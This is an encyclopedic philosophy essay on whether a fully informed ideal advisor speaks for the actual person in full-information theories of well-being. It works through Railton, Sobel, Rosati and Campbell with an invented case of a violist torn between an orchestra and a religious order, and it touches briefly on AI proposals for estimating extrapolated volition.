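# Whether a fully informed, idealized advisor still speaks for the actual person

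## What an ideal advisor is and why philosophers proposed one

In the philosophy of well-being, an ideal advisor is a hypothetical version of a person, fully informed and free of reasoning errors, who says what the actual person, with their limited knowledge and present cares, should want. Philosophers who defend a full-information account hold that a person's good is what this advisor would want for them. "Good" here means what makes that person's own life go better, leaving moral duty aside. Henry Sidgwick discussed an early version in the 1870s, and Peter Railton gave the idea its best-known form in 1986. Since the 1990s, critics have asked whether someone so thoroughly changed still speaks for the actual person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist, made the dispute practical in 2004 by proposing that an advanced AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

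### From desires to advice

The simplest way to tie a person's good to that person is to say that a thing is good for someone because they want it. *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, bases the case for this view on the claim that even happiness, health and knowledge seem good for someone only if they want them. According to Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), philosophers from Hobbes onward defined the good in terms of desire because they despaired of finding an independent notion of it.

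Actual desires make a poor guide, though. A LessWrong post that crazy88 co-wrote describes a person who wants to drink what is in a glass, believing it is water when it is bleach. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two more examples: a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, and someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste. Ignorance can make people want things that will hurt them, and it can also keep them from wanting things they would enjoy.

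An obvious repair is to count what the person would want if informed. That handles the bleach case, and also one from the economist John Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B when only medicine A works against his type of infection. Harsanyi concludes that Ron's informed preference is for A, although Ron has never expressed it. Informing Ron changes only one false belief.

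The repair also fails, though less dramatically. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the session times. Their fully informed self already knows the times and has no wish to look them up. If the person's good were whatever the informed self wants, looking up the times would do nothing for them, which is plainly false. Shemmer gives a bigger example, in which a labourer with little schooling has an informed self who has learned mathematics, knows the joy of proving theorems and longs for a hard problem. That longing has almost no bearing on what would make the labourer's life go well.

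Both cases go wrong because the person is meant to copy their informed self, even though information changes what a person needs as well as what they know. Philosophers therefore moved from this example form to an advice form, in which the informed self says what the actual person should want. The informed moviegoer would say that someone who doesn't know the times should want to look them up.

### Railton's definition

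Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, begins with an actual individual, A, and gives A unlimited powers of thought and imagination, together with complete knowledge of A's own constitution, circumstances and history. The result is A+, who also makes no mistakes in fitting means to ends. Railton then asks A+ what A+ would want A to want, were A+ to find himself in A's condition and circumstances. With S for the actual person and S+ for the informed version, the definition is:

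*X is good for S if and only if S+ would want S to want X, supposing S+ were in S's circumstances.*

On this account, S+, the fully informed version of a person S, wants S to want certain things. S+ draws on full information, but the advice suits someone who lacks it because it concerns what S is to want. Railton roughly describes a person's good as "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing."

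Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which is hard to notice in oneself, and milk would upset his stomach and dehydrate him further. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows this. He also knows how unappealing Lonnie would find clear liquids and how quickly they would help. He would therefore want himself to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place. Lonnie-Plus needs no new ultimate aims to reach this conclusion, because Lonnie already wants to feel better and Lonnie-Plus knows what would help.

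Railton thinks that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation make clear liquids good for him, and that the advisor's wants only reflect those facts. He compares the advisor to a physicist with perfect information who assigns the right probability to a radioactive decay. The laws of physics explain the estimate, which itself explains nothing about the atoms. He suggests that a good enough theory of how desires vary with beliefs would let one drop the imaginary A+ altogether. Subjectivists can use the same formula to make a stronger claim. On Sobel's definition, an account of well-being is subjective only if the person's desires ground their good rather than just track it.

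The advice form also may not keep the advisor's own desires out of the advice. Railton concedes in a footnote that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside his own desires when he imagines being A, much as a survey can alter the preferences it samples. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post, gives an example in which S's strongest desire is to die rather than ever become stupider than before, and S+ keeps that desire. Asked what to want if he found himself in S's condition, S+ sees an appalling mental decline and wants to die, though S has not declined at all. The post offers two fixes, one that ties the desire to S's actual level of intelligence and another that has S+ reason under the hypothesis that he is, and always has been, in S's condition. Either seems to handle the case, but each must specify which of the advisor's reactions to discount, and Railton's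 definition does not supply a general rule for that.

### Predecessors, and a different ideal figure

Railton was refining an old idea. Sobel identifies a precursor in John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges, on which the better of two options is the one preferred by people fully acquainted with both. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, considered defining a person's good on the whole as what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to them and fully realized those consequences in imagination. The definition specifies what they would desire "now" because some ways of living corrupt desire, and a person who ends up content with a lesser life has not thereby achieved their good. Sidgwick thought this definition admissible but preferred one that included a dictate of reason to pursue one's good. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published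 in 1971, held that a person's good is determined by the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts, including what carrying it out would be like. In 1979 Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant information available to the science of the day. In 1982 Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those they would have with all the relevant facts, the greatest possible care in reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Railton removed Brandt's limit on the information and appealed to what the informed person would advise, not just what they would want. Connie Rosati, a critic, introduced the label "Ideal Advisor" in 1995. Philosophers still disagree about these theories. In 2025 Fumagalli defended them in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*,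 while Zhuang criticized Railton's version in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*.

The ideal advisor differs from the ideal observer, which Roderick Firth described in 1952. Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts and is impartial. Firth used its reactions to analyse moral judgments, so one observer serves for everybody. Each person has their own ideal advisor, which is built from their psychology, is partial to them, and gives verdicts about their life. The objection that it fails to represent someone therefore applies to the advisor but not to the observer, which was never meant to represent anyone in particular. If the objection succeeds, that person loses the reason to consult their ideal advisor rather than some other well-informed person.

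### Two intuitions in tension

Don Loeb, another critic of these accounts, traces the trouble to two intuitions: that a person's good must connect with what motivates that person, and that motivations formed with better information are better. Both are hard to give up. Without the first, a stranger's list of worthwhile activities could determine someone's good even if nothing on it moved them. The second is needed to deny that the bleach is good for whoever wants it.

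According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Loeb argues that a full-information account can satisfy either intuition but not both. Brandt's version stays close to the actual person, since it concerns how *they* would respond to more information, but it ignores facts they could never take in, even when those facts affect how their life will go. Railton's version includes all the facts, but it relies on the desires of an enhanced self, which makes it harder to explain why people are moved to pursue their own good.

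This seems too strong for small corrections. Someone who told Lonnie about the dehydration would probably win his agreement immediately, and then his good would both connect with his motives and reflect the facts. The intuitions conflict more as the amount of information grows, and most where absorbing it would change what the person cares about.

In an invented case, Ana is a twenty-six-year-old violist who has been offered a permanent seat in an orchestra and accepted as a novice by a contemplative religious order whose rule leaves no room for a career in music. She lacks some ordinary information, such as whether the orchestra is solvent, whether her tendons will hold up, and how many novices leave within two years. An advisor who filled those gaps would be doing for Ana roughly what Lonnie-Plus does for Lonnie. But Ana also doesn't know what it is like to have prayed or performed for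 thirty years, and either life would change her standards for judging the other. She might find her old ambition childish after decades in the order, or think the convent would have wasted her if she had spent those decades in the orchestra.

Ana-Plus is supposed to understand both lives from the inside and then advise Ana. Sobel and Rosati each argue that no single advisor could take in and compare such different lives, and Rosati adds that the actual person might not care about the advisor's verdict. Shemmer describes a case close to Ana's, in which the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require, and then wants the actual person to convert too. From the actual person's standpoint, converting would be unreasonable, even after learning that their informed self recommends it.

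### Three tests of speaking for a person

Whether Ana-Plus speaks for Ana depends on three things, which can come apart.

The verdict has to derive from Ana's own attitudes, as desire-based accounts generally require. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* says that the ends used to judge someone's life must not be "completely alien" to that person's own. An advisor with Ana's memories who applied a fixed ranking of human lives would not meet this requirement, however wise the ranking. Railton's advisor may also fail to meet it, though less visibly. Shemmer points out that the advisor, S+, needs some standard for getting from what he wants for himself to what the actual person, S, should want, and the definition gives none. Suppose the advisor has come to love fine wine but recommends something cheaper to the actual person, who would not enjoy the fine wine enough to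 justify the price. The advice is sensible, but Shemmer objects that it relies on the notions of pleasure and well-being that the account was meant to explain. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent has the same defect, since benevolence means wanting what is good for someone. Two advisors could therefore start from Ana's attitudes, apply different standards of benevolence and send her to different places.

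Ana's attitudes also have to change through understanding, and not merely through the process that delivers it. One could try to avoid the issue by forbidding any change in ultimate aims, but *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* observes that S+ would then have little to do beyond working out how to satisfy the aims S already has. This is no great help to Ana if her deepest aims conflict. If ultimate aims may change, it matters how they change. The post imagines that human psychology is such that learning every fact about snails triggers an ultimate desire to count blades of grass. The information causes the desire but doesn't support it, and the post denies that the desire has any authority. A commenter replies that a defender could accept the odd result, since actual people probably aren't built that way, and that an informed advisor would notice where the desire came from and might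 well want to be rid of it. That reply works better for the snail case than for Brandt's procedure, which changes desires by repeated vivid exposure. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that Brandt conflates conditioning with deliberation.

Railton would probably not accept this requirement in full. He allows that an adjustment of desire to belief might be "merely psychological", and says that naturalistic theories of value treat such adjustments as basic. Still, the distinction matters for Ana. If Ana-Plus favours the order because she has grasped what the sisters find in silence, her preference bears on Ana's choice. But if simulated decades of silence wore down her interest in anything else, it is hard to see why Ana should count the resulting preference as a discovery about her own good.

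Finally, Ana must have reason to heed the verdict. Railton has a plausible explanation of why she would when her doubts are ordinary ones. People who wonder whether something they want is really good for them usually suspect that they know too little or have not thought clearly. Learning that they would still want themselves to want it if they had full information and made no errors should ease that worry, and learning that they would not should deepen it. The explanation is weaker when the advisor's tastes have come to differ greatly from the person's. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati, gives the example of someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to order a chocolate pie.

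A person can also have reason to heed an advisor who does not represent her. A surgeon who examines Ana's tendons may give her an excellent reason to turn down the orchestra, but the surgeon does not speak for her. Ana-Plus is supposed to have that kind of authority and also to judge from what Ana herself cares about.

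## How the advisor could learn what every possible life is like

Ana-Plus cannot advise Ana on the convent and the orchestra without knowing what each life would be like for Ana. Sobel explains why in his 2009 defence of subjectivism. A desire that rests on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, a desire for the option as imagined rather than as it is, and informing the advisor removes the mismatch. He borrows Sidgwick's phrase for what the advisor needs, a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". Such a forecast must include how the life would feel as well as facts about salary and health.

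The same rationale limits what the advisor has to know. Sobel notes that the philosopher David Lewis, who defended a related theory of value, required only completely accurate powers of imagination, not knowledge of every true proposition. Ana-Plus does not need to know the boiling point of tungsten, for example. But Sobel also accepts that an idealization procedure loses this justification to the extent that it cannot guarantee the forecast, so the justification depends on whether any procedure can. The advisor might read descriptions of the lives, live them one after another, or live them with amnesia in between.

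### Learning from reports

On the report model, Ana-Plus reads every true description of both lives, including the order's timetable, diaries by sisters who stayed and sisters who left, and hour-by-hour accounts of orchestral tours. She has time to absorb it all and reasons about it without mistakes.

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that the full-information approach is unworkable. One of its premises, as crazy88's post summarizes it, is that some lives can't be evaluated without experiencing them. If that is right, reports such as the diaries leave out something Ana-Plus needs to form a preference, however many there are.

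Twenty years later the philosopher L. A. Paul developed a similar idea in the book *Transformative Experience*. Under Paul's definition, quoted in *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination*, an experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without having that kind of experience. A personally transformative experience changes the person in some fundamental way, for example by changing their core preferences. Transformative experiences in Paul's full sense do both. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats Paul's example of tasting durian, a fruit, which changes what people know but probably not who they are. Someone who has never tasted it can hear that it smells like dead rats and that people either love or despise it, and still not know what it tastes like or how they would value the taste. Paul's standard example of an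 experience that does both is becoming a parent. *Becoming a Vampire* gives a fanciful example, since nobody can know what it is like to be a vampire until they are one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* connects the claim to Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary may know the physics of colour and have read extensive testimony about red, yet she seems to learn something when she first sees it. On the report model, Ana-Plus knows the convent roughly as Mary knows red before she leaves the room.

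Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know about an experience before they have it. Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Sharadin argues from familiar parts of the experience. Parents are short of sleep and money, and so are many philosophy graduate students. Paul replies to Harman that if the earlier experience was similar enough, the transformation had already happened. This reply protects her definition of transformative experience, but it also means that whether reports are enough depends on what the person has already lived through. Ana may have spent a week on a silent retreat, but that is probably not similar enough to taking a permanent vow.

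Other critics think the problem is a weak imagination. Kind holds that transformative experiences differ from ordinary ones only in how hard they are to imagine, so someone with a good enough imagination could start from babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood. Arpaly thinks people fail to imagine such experiences because the relevant details don't occur to them, much as few people have considered that a giraffe's coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. These replies work better for ideal advisors than for ordinary people, because Railton gives the advisor unlimited powers of imagination. If a weak imagination is the only obstacle, Ana-Plus doesn't face it.

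Sobel's premise is therefore less secure than it first appears, at least for lives made up of familiar kinds of experience, and most secure for lives that involve unfamiliar kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies gaining or losing a sense as the hardest case for both replies, because the person seems to have no relevantly similar experience to build on. A defender could reply that an unlimited imagination would supply even this experience. But imagining thirty years of convent life in full, including the boredom and the changes in what Ana cared about, would be hard to tell apart from living those years. The advisor would then no longer be learning from reports, and would face whatever problems come with living the lives.

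The advisor can't learn what a life is like from statistics either. Moss gives an example in which half of the people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who may decline one can't conclude that their own chance of finding birth miraculous is a half. Ana would likewise need to know whether giving up a musical career makes her different from the other sisters. Ana-Plus could perhaps work that out from her complete knowledge of Ana's psychology. She would then know how likely Ana was to be content, but still not what that contentment was like.

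### The same facts in different forms

Brandt paid more attention than most to how information reaches a person. He called his test cognitive psychotherapy, and it requires repeated, vivid exposure to the facts and that the person call them to mind at a suitable time. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), J. David Velleman objected that we can represent the same facts in many ways, and that different representations move us differently, so "vividly informed" does not pick out a single state of mind.

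Suppose that four in ten novices leave Ana's order within two years. Ana-Plus could learn this from a statistic, a letter from a woman who left, or a film of six sisters singing where ten used to sing. All three can be accurate, and the letter and the film can each be as vivid as anyone likes. The letter might put her off joining, while the film might make her want to join. Telling her to use the most vivid version doesn't settle which one to use, because the letter conveys doubt more vividly and the film conveys loyalty more vividly.

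A case in Campbell's *Phenomenal Well-Being* (2006) shows how large the difference can be, although he uses it to ask whose appraisal of a life should count. Jackie believes her marriage is a success and doesn't know that her husband has been having an affair with her sister for years. She watches a film about a woman in the same position and judges that woman's life most pitiable. Then she goes home and learns about the affair. She may decide that her own life is worse than she had thought but not pitiable, since it also contains friendships, pleasures and projects she had undervalued. The relevant facts are the same in both cases. Campbell leaves open whether her judgment of the woman in the film was impartial or merely cold, and whether her judgment of her own life is more sensitive or just defensive.

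A defender could give Ana-Plus every accurate representation, but she would still have to receive them in some order and with some emphasis, and the word "vivid" doesn't determine either. Sobel's rationale suggests a better answer, which is to use the representation that best conveys what living the option would be like. That would exclude a film whose music made the convent seem lovelier than it is. This approach seems to work fairly well for facts about experience, but less well for facts that matter to people without ever entering their experience. If Jackie never learned of the affair, an accurate forecast of her experience would show a happy marriage, but the advisor would still need some representation of the affair.

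Where experience is what matters, the most direct way to get the representation right is to have the advisor live the life.

### Living the lives in sequence

On the serial model, the advisor lives one possible life, keeps the memory of it, and goes on to the next. Ana-Plus might play in the orchestra for thirty years, return to the age of twenty-six, and then spend thirty years in the order.

The difficulty is that each life changes how the advisor experiences the ones after it. In Sobel's example, an advisor who has been through many first kisses cannot experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone would. Campbell imagines a person whose possible lives all include 1963. News of John F. Kennedy's assassination would have its genuine effect on the advisor only once, whereas the actual person would hear it for the first time in whichever life they led.

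In Ana's case, this colouring means that whichever life Ana-Plus leads second is not one that Ana could lead. If Ana-Plus plays in the orchestra first, she has already had the career she gives up when she takes her vows. Ana would be giving up the chance to find out how good she could have become, and living with that might be the hardest part of her first years in the convent. Ana-Plus cannot feel the loss in the same way. If she begins with the convent instead, she comes to her first rehearsal after thirty years of silence, and may find it hard to take seriously a young player's fear of losing her seat.

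More information cannot fix this, because the advisor already knows too much. Part of what any life is like comes from not knowing how it will turn out or what the alternatives would have been. Sobel compares idealizing desires to a careful ice cream tasting, in which the organizers might vary the order of the flavours and have tasters cleanse their palates in between. Varying the order of Ana's lives would show how much the order matters, but Ana-Plus would still need the equivalent of a clean palate to experience each later life untainted by the earlier ones.

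### Living, forgetting and remembering

In Sobel's amnesia model, the advisor lives one life, forgets it, and then lives the next as though it were the only one. A first kiss therefore feels like a first kiss in every life. When Ana-Plus takes her vows, she doesn't know she ever held the orchestra seat, so she gives up what Ana would give up. After the last life, all the memories come back and the advisor forms a view.

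In Campbell's more detailed version of the model, the idealized agent can enter any of the paths open to the actual person from a given moment, as often as she likes. While inside a life, she is completely absorbed in it and doesn't remember being an idealized agent. Campbell compares this to a dream that the dreamer takes for reality while it lasts and recalls vividly on waking. The agent must also remember how each moment felt at the time, whatever the person living the life later came to think of it. If Ana at fifty-six looks back on a miserable second year in the convent as a necessary trial, Ana-Plus must still remember it as miserable.

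The model deals well with Loeb's worry that repetition would leave the advisor bored, bitter or indifferent. Campbell replies that, with amnesia, each repetition is exactly like the first time. The advisor might still tire of remembering the lives, though Campbell doubts it.

Campbell's purpose is narrower than Railton's. He wants to rank lives by how satisfying they feel to the person living them, so his agent only has to rate them, whereas Railton's advisor has to want something for the actual person. Much of Campbell's defence depends on this difference.

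### Whether remembering a life is enough

By the time the memories return, all the lives together have shaped the advisor's evaluative standpoint (what the advisor cares about and how they tend to judge). The person who lived any one of those lives judged it from a different standpoint. Sobel objects that suddenly recalling a life from the advisor's standpoint may be very unlike living it from that person's, so an advisor who has lived a life may still be unable to evaluate it properly.

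Suppose that Ana, in her twentieth year in the order, keeps an all-night vigil and is happier than she has ever been because she believes God is listening. Ana-Plus also remembers forty years as a contented atheist. She can recall the cold floor and the words of the psalms, but it is much less clear whether she can recall the happiness as it was, since it depended on a belief she may no longer hold. She might remember the night as touching, or even embarrassing.

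Bailey (2023), in *What must be lost*, gives this worry some independent support. Bailey uses "sensibility" for a person's emotional orientation to the world, which shapes how good or bad things appear to them. Bailey argues that some changes in sensibility put at risk a person's knowledge of what their earlier experiences were like, and also make them lose their grasp of how their earlier outlook made sense. Ordinary people can face both problems after a single change, and Ana-Plus goes through a great many. The first is only a risk, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists as an open research question whether transformative experiences cut people off from what earlier experiences were like. The second is a definite loss where such a change occurs, and it could leave Ana-Plus knowing that the vigil was joyful without seeing why it made sense to rejoice.

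Campbell answers a related objection, adapted from Rosati, that an advisor too obtuse to appreciate other people's viewpoints would become obtuse again on waking from each life and would remember it obtusely. He replies that so many changes of perspective would probably make her less obtuse. He adds that the traits a person has during an experience largely determine what they will remember of it. A dinner guest who notices the dessert and a kind gesture from someone usually unkind will remember the evening that way, and so will an advisor who lives the evening as that guest. The advisor's own traits could distort the memory only afterwards, and she can always relive the evening.

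This is a good answer to worries about forgetting and selective attention, but Ana-Plus could remember every detail of the vigil in the right proportions and still be unmoved by it. Campbell's comparison with dreams counts against him, since people often wake clearly remembering that something terrified them but can't see what was frightening about it. Going back to the convent doesn't help much either, because the vigil is joyful again while she is inside, but Ana-Plus forms her judgment after she comes out, when her standpoint has changed back.

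Campbell's agent may escape the difficulty. Someone who no longer feels the fear can still report that a dream was very frightening, and rating an experience requires little more than that. Campbell suggests that a lab rat might do it by pressing levers. But Ana-Plus has to form a desire about which life Ana should want. If she remembers only that the vigil felt wonderful, she is again relying on a report, this time her own. She could record a verdict during each life before forgetting it, but she would then have verdicts from different standpoints, a version of what Sobel calls the problem of too many voices.

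### Madness, and the stipulation of sanity

Sobel also argues that the amnesia process might drive the advisor insane, and that an insane advisor could not judge what to recommend. Ana's choice looks like a choice between two lives, but the paths open to a twenty-six-year-old are enormously many: convents with and without a crisis of faith, careers with and without injured tendons, marriages, children, bereavements. Ana-Plus would recover all of them at once, including the memory of having died many times and of having loved children who exist only in some of the lives. (Sobel has a separate worry that a sane advisor might look down from such heights and judge the actual person better off dead.)

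One could reply by stipulating that the advisor stays sane. Full-information accounts already stipulate perfect reasoning and complete knowledge, so this seems a small addition. But crazy88's post raises the possibility that the process would drive mad any version of the person similar enough to set the standard for that person's good. In that case, requiring sanity would leave no suitable advisor.

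Both sides are guessing about a mind nobody has observed, so the counter-reply is at most a possibility. But the stipulation that Ana-Plus comes through sane doesn't specify what has changed about her to make that possible. In a passage Campbell quotes, Velleman argues more generally that people cannot in fact know everything, so someone who did would need a significantly altered psychology. He adds that many different alterations "would do the trick", and that the person might want different things depending on which one was made.

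If the alteration dulls Ana-Plus's emotions, she can remember a thousand bereavements calmly, but she loses the emotional half of Sidgwick's forecast, which was the reason for having her live the lives at all. If it instead makes her detached, so that she regards each life as one among many, she might well stay sane, but she may then favour a contemplative order before she has considered anything specific about it. A defender would do better to enlarge her capacity to bear the memories and leave her feelings as they are. This is probably the best version of the stipulation, but it still assumes that Ana's ways of caring about things would survive the enlargement. If they would not, the sane advisor is too unlike Ana to set the standard for her good.

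Ana-Plus might avoid the madness without being changed so much if she recovered her memories of one life at a time and rested in between. But the memories she had already recovered would then affect how she received the next ones, so the problem with the serial model would return when she remembered the lives.

Campbell thinks his own agent avoids Velleman's problem, because agents who rate only how satisfying a life felt should agree regardless of how they were idealized. He concedes that on Railton's model, subtle changes in the idealization process may affect the advisor's assessment. The insanity objection is speculative as a prediction, but it is hard to answer without choosing one of those changes.

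crazy88's post suggests doing without amnesia altogether. Drawing on a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it describes a procedure in which an AI would simulate many versions of the person, each developing along a different path, and some of them would form a parliament to vote and trade. No version has to forget one life to live another, or to carry the memories of them all. Madness could still enter through the choice of members, since if most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, a random selection might lead to "a vote by the mad". And no member has had the experience needed to compare their own life with all the others. The Ana who entered the convent would know the orchestra only from what the violist told her, and the violist would know the convent only from her.

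## Whether an advisor who has lived every life can compare them

Suppose Ana-Plus comes through the amnesia procedure sane and accurately remembers living thirty years in the convent and thirty in the orchestra. She now has to prefer one of these lives for Ana. Rosati argued in 1995 that such an advisor would have no basis left for preferring either. A year earlier, Sobel had raised a different problem, that a person has many advisors who may disagree.

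### An advisor with no tastes of her own

Rosati's argument, as Norlin reports it, starts from a contrast with ice cream. Someone choosing between licorice and peach can try both and pick one, because eating either flavour doesn't change their tastes. The careful ice cream tasting that Sobel describes relies on this. However many flavours the taster tries, they still have the same tastes at the end and can say which was best.

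Choosing between lives partly means choosing which sensibilities to have. In Rosati's example, one life is spent attending sympathetically to other people and the other is stubbornly obtuse, so whoever chooses between them is deciding whether to cultivate certain sensibilities or suppress them. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would have to be so "chameleon-like", in Norlin's phrase, that she had no independent personality on which to base a preference.

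This makes it hard for Ana-Plus to compare the two lives. If she comes out of them with a settled character, perhaps a patient and inward one, she looks back on the orchestra as a patient and inward person would, and no longer fully appreciates it. If she can still see each life exactly as Ana would while living it, she feels the full attraction of both, and it is unclear what would make her prefer one.

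A defender could deny that knowing what a life is like requires having the sensibility that goes with it. *Against utilitarianism*, the blogger gwern's survey of replies to Sobel, describes a 2006 dissertation in which Anton Tupa takes this view. Tupa thinks an advisor could assess a life flawlessly from propositional knowledge, without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it, and doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. If so, Ana-Plus could keep one character throughout. But a defender who accepts this gives up the idea that some lives have to be experienced to be evaluated, and still has to say whose character Ana-Plus keeps.

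The obvious answer is Ana's, as it is at twenty-six. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, makes it more attractive. Rosati had complained that full-information accounts identify a person with their current motivational system, and so can't properly address questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are part of that system. If Ana already wants to become less vain, Ana-Plus can use that wish to judge between two characters Ana might acquire. I expect many people have ideals of this kind, but these ideals don't always favour one option. Ana might admire both the sisters' humility and musicians who refuse to settle for being merely good.

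Norlin is not persuaded that Rosati has shown the advisor to be impossible. He thinks she can only insist that trying to imagine such a person leads to "vexing problems". He seems right, because her premise concerns what normal people need in order to appreciate a life, and Ana-Plus is not a normal person. But a defender of Railton's definition needs to show more than that such an advisor is possible. The definition ties Ana's good to what Ana-Plus would want, so something has to determine what she would want. If one fully informed Ana-Plus could be inclined to solitude and another to applause, showing that both are possible doesn't settle what Ana-Plus would want.

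Norlin also points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know about the options. Rosati might be able to accept an account that required only what the person is capable of knowing. Fumagalli similarly calls the version with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities "untenable", and defends one on which incompletely informed and partly inconsistent preferences can count. Such an advisor could tell Ana about the orchestra's finances and her tendons while keeping Ana's character. But this advisor wouldn't know what thirty years in the convent would be like, which is much of what Ana wanted to find out.

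### Too many voices

Giving Ana-Plus Ana's character at twenty-six also raises the question of why that age should be special. Sobel's "too many voices" objection is that a person's evaluative standpoint changes over time, so the views of their fully informed self change too. Ana therefore has one advisor for each time in her life, and their advice may conflict. Her later standpoints also depend on what she does, since she would learn to care about different things in the convent than in the orchestra.

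Full information probably wouldn't bring the advisors into agreement, as Bykvist (2007) explains in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. Telling people how their attitudes will change does help in some cases. A bachelor may want to be married only on condition that he would still want it once married, and he will lose interest if he learns that he wouldn't. But ideals don't usually depend on their own persistence. Someone who wants to be honest in ten years wants this even if they will have stopped caring about honesty by then. If the violist thinks that wasting a talent is wrong, hearing that she would stop thinking so in the convent may only make her more opposed to going. Stipulating that ideal attitudes always track what is objectively desirable would guarantee agreement, but Bykvist notes that the attitudes would then contribute nothing to the theory.

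Another option is to pick one standpoint and ignore the rest, which crazy88's post calls ad hoc. If Ana's standpoint at twenty-six is the one that counts, her tastes at that age determine how well her life goes even if she later becomes someone very different. Bykvist objects that a theory based on preferences was supposed to be sensitive to such changes. Using the standpoint of whoever she becomes is no better. If she would come to prefer whichever life she chose, then the convent is best if she enters it and the orchestra is best if she joins it, and neither fact helps her choose.

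### Why adding up the verdicts is not neutral

The remaining option is to combine the standpoints, most simply by adding their ratings. Let *a* be Ana's informed standpoint after thirty years in the order, and *b* the one after thirty years in the orchestra. Suppose she would rate the order 9 and music 4 from *a*, but the order 3 and music 8 from *b*.

| | The order | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Standpoint *a* | 9 | 4 |
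| Standpoint *b* | 3 | 8 |
| Sum | 12 | 12 |
| Sum with *b*'s scale doubled | 15 | 20 |
| Sum with *a*'s scale doubled | 21 | 16 |

Both sums are 12. Doubling *b*'s scale puts music ahead, 20 to 15, and doubling *a*'s puts the order ahead, 21 to 16. Yet doubling a standpoint's scale doesn't change what Ana prefers from that standpoint.

Standard decision theory measures strength of preference with gambles. Suppose Ana could also write advertising jingles, and from standpoint *b* she is indifferent between that and a gamble with a 40% chance of music and a 60% chance of the order. Jingles then lie two fifths of the way up from the order to music, which gives them a rating of 5. Gambles like this fix the ratios between gaps on a single scale, but not its zero or its unit. If the ratings *u* represent Ana's preferences from standpoint *b*, so do the ratings *ku* + *c*, for any positive number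 *k* and any number *c*. The choice of *c* doesn't affect the comparison, because it adds the same amount to both sums, but *k* determines how much *b*'s preference for music counts against *a*'s preference for the order. The original tie assumed that a gap of five points means the same in both standpoints.

Economists and philosophers know this problem from comparisons between people. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, explain that each person's preferences form a separate ranking, and that two such rankings have no obvious common scale. crazy88 notes in a post that the same difficulty arises for one person at different times. Sharing a body and a past doesn't provide a way to convert *a*'s points into *b*'s.

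One proposed solution uses what Greaves and Lederman call extended preferences, which cover who one is as well as what one gets. In their example, Makena likes meat and Laurence likes fish, but each can also have a preference between being Makena eating meat, with Makena's tastes, and being Laurence eating fish, with Laurence's tastes. Ana-Plus would similarly compare being the nun in the convent, with the nun's cares, to being the violist on tour, with the violist's cares. This ranking would supply the missing scale. Harsanyi held that everyone ultimately has the same extended preferences, but Greaves and Lederman argue that this is false if "fully informed and rational" has roughly its usual meaning. If they are right, the nun and the violist may disagree about this comparison too, and would then need a way to combine their extended preferences.

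### A parliament of simulated selves

Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, who wrote crazy88's post, would have a parliament of simulated selves from different lives and ages settle the disagreement by voting and trading.

Trading has an advantage over adding because nobody has to convert the nun's scale into the violist's. If the two have one seat each, they deadlock on a straight vote, but they might agree that Ana should play for five years and then enter the order. Each only has to compare this deal with her other options by her own standards, so doubling every value on either scale wouldn't change the result.

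But the result depends on other choices. If Ana will keep playing when there is no deal, the violist has little reason to concede anything. The result also depends on how seats are allocated. An orchestral career could lead to hundreds of distinguishable lives, with different injuries, marriages and cities, while the order's rule keeps its members' lives much alike. The violists would therefore have a large majority if each distinguishable life got a seat, but would tie if each vocation got one. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that the model might require careful selection of members. They also leave open whether members used to an idealized existence would be biased against Ana's more limited life, and what anyone would owe to simulated people who might be moral agents.

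They reply that the parliament is meant to help an AI estimate Ana's personal extrapolated volition (what she would want if she knew more and reasoned better), not to define her good, and that an estimate can be useful without being exact. They add that they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew how their parliaments had voted. This is plausible, particularly for lopsided votes. If nearly all the simulated Anas, including most of the nuns, voted against the convent, Ana would have good reason to hesitate. But when the vote is close enough for the seating rules to decide it, it's unclear what the parliament is estimating, since nothing in Ana's attitudes makes one set of rules more accurate than another.

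### Weighing past, present and future selves

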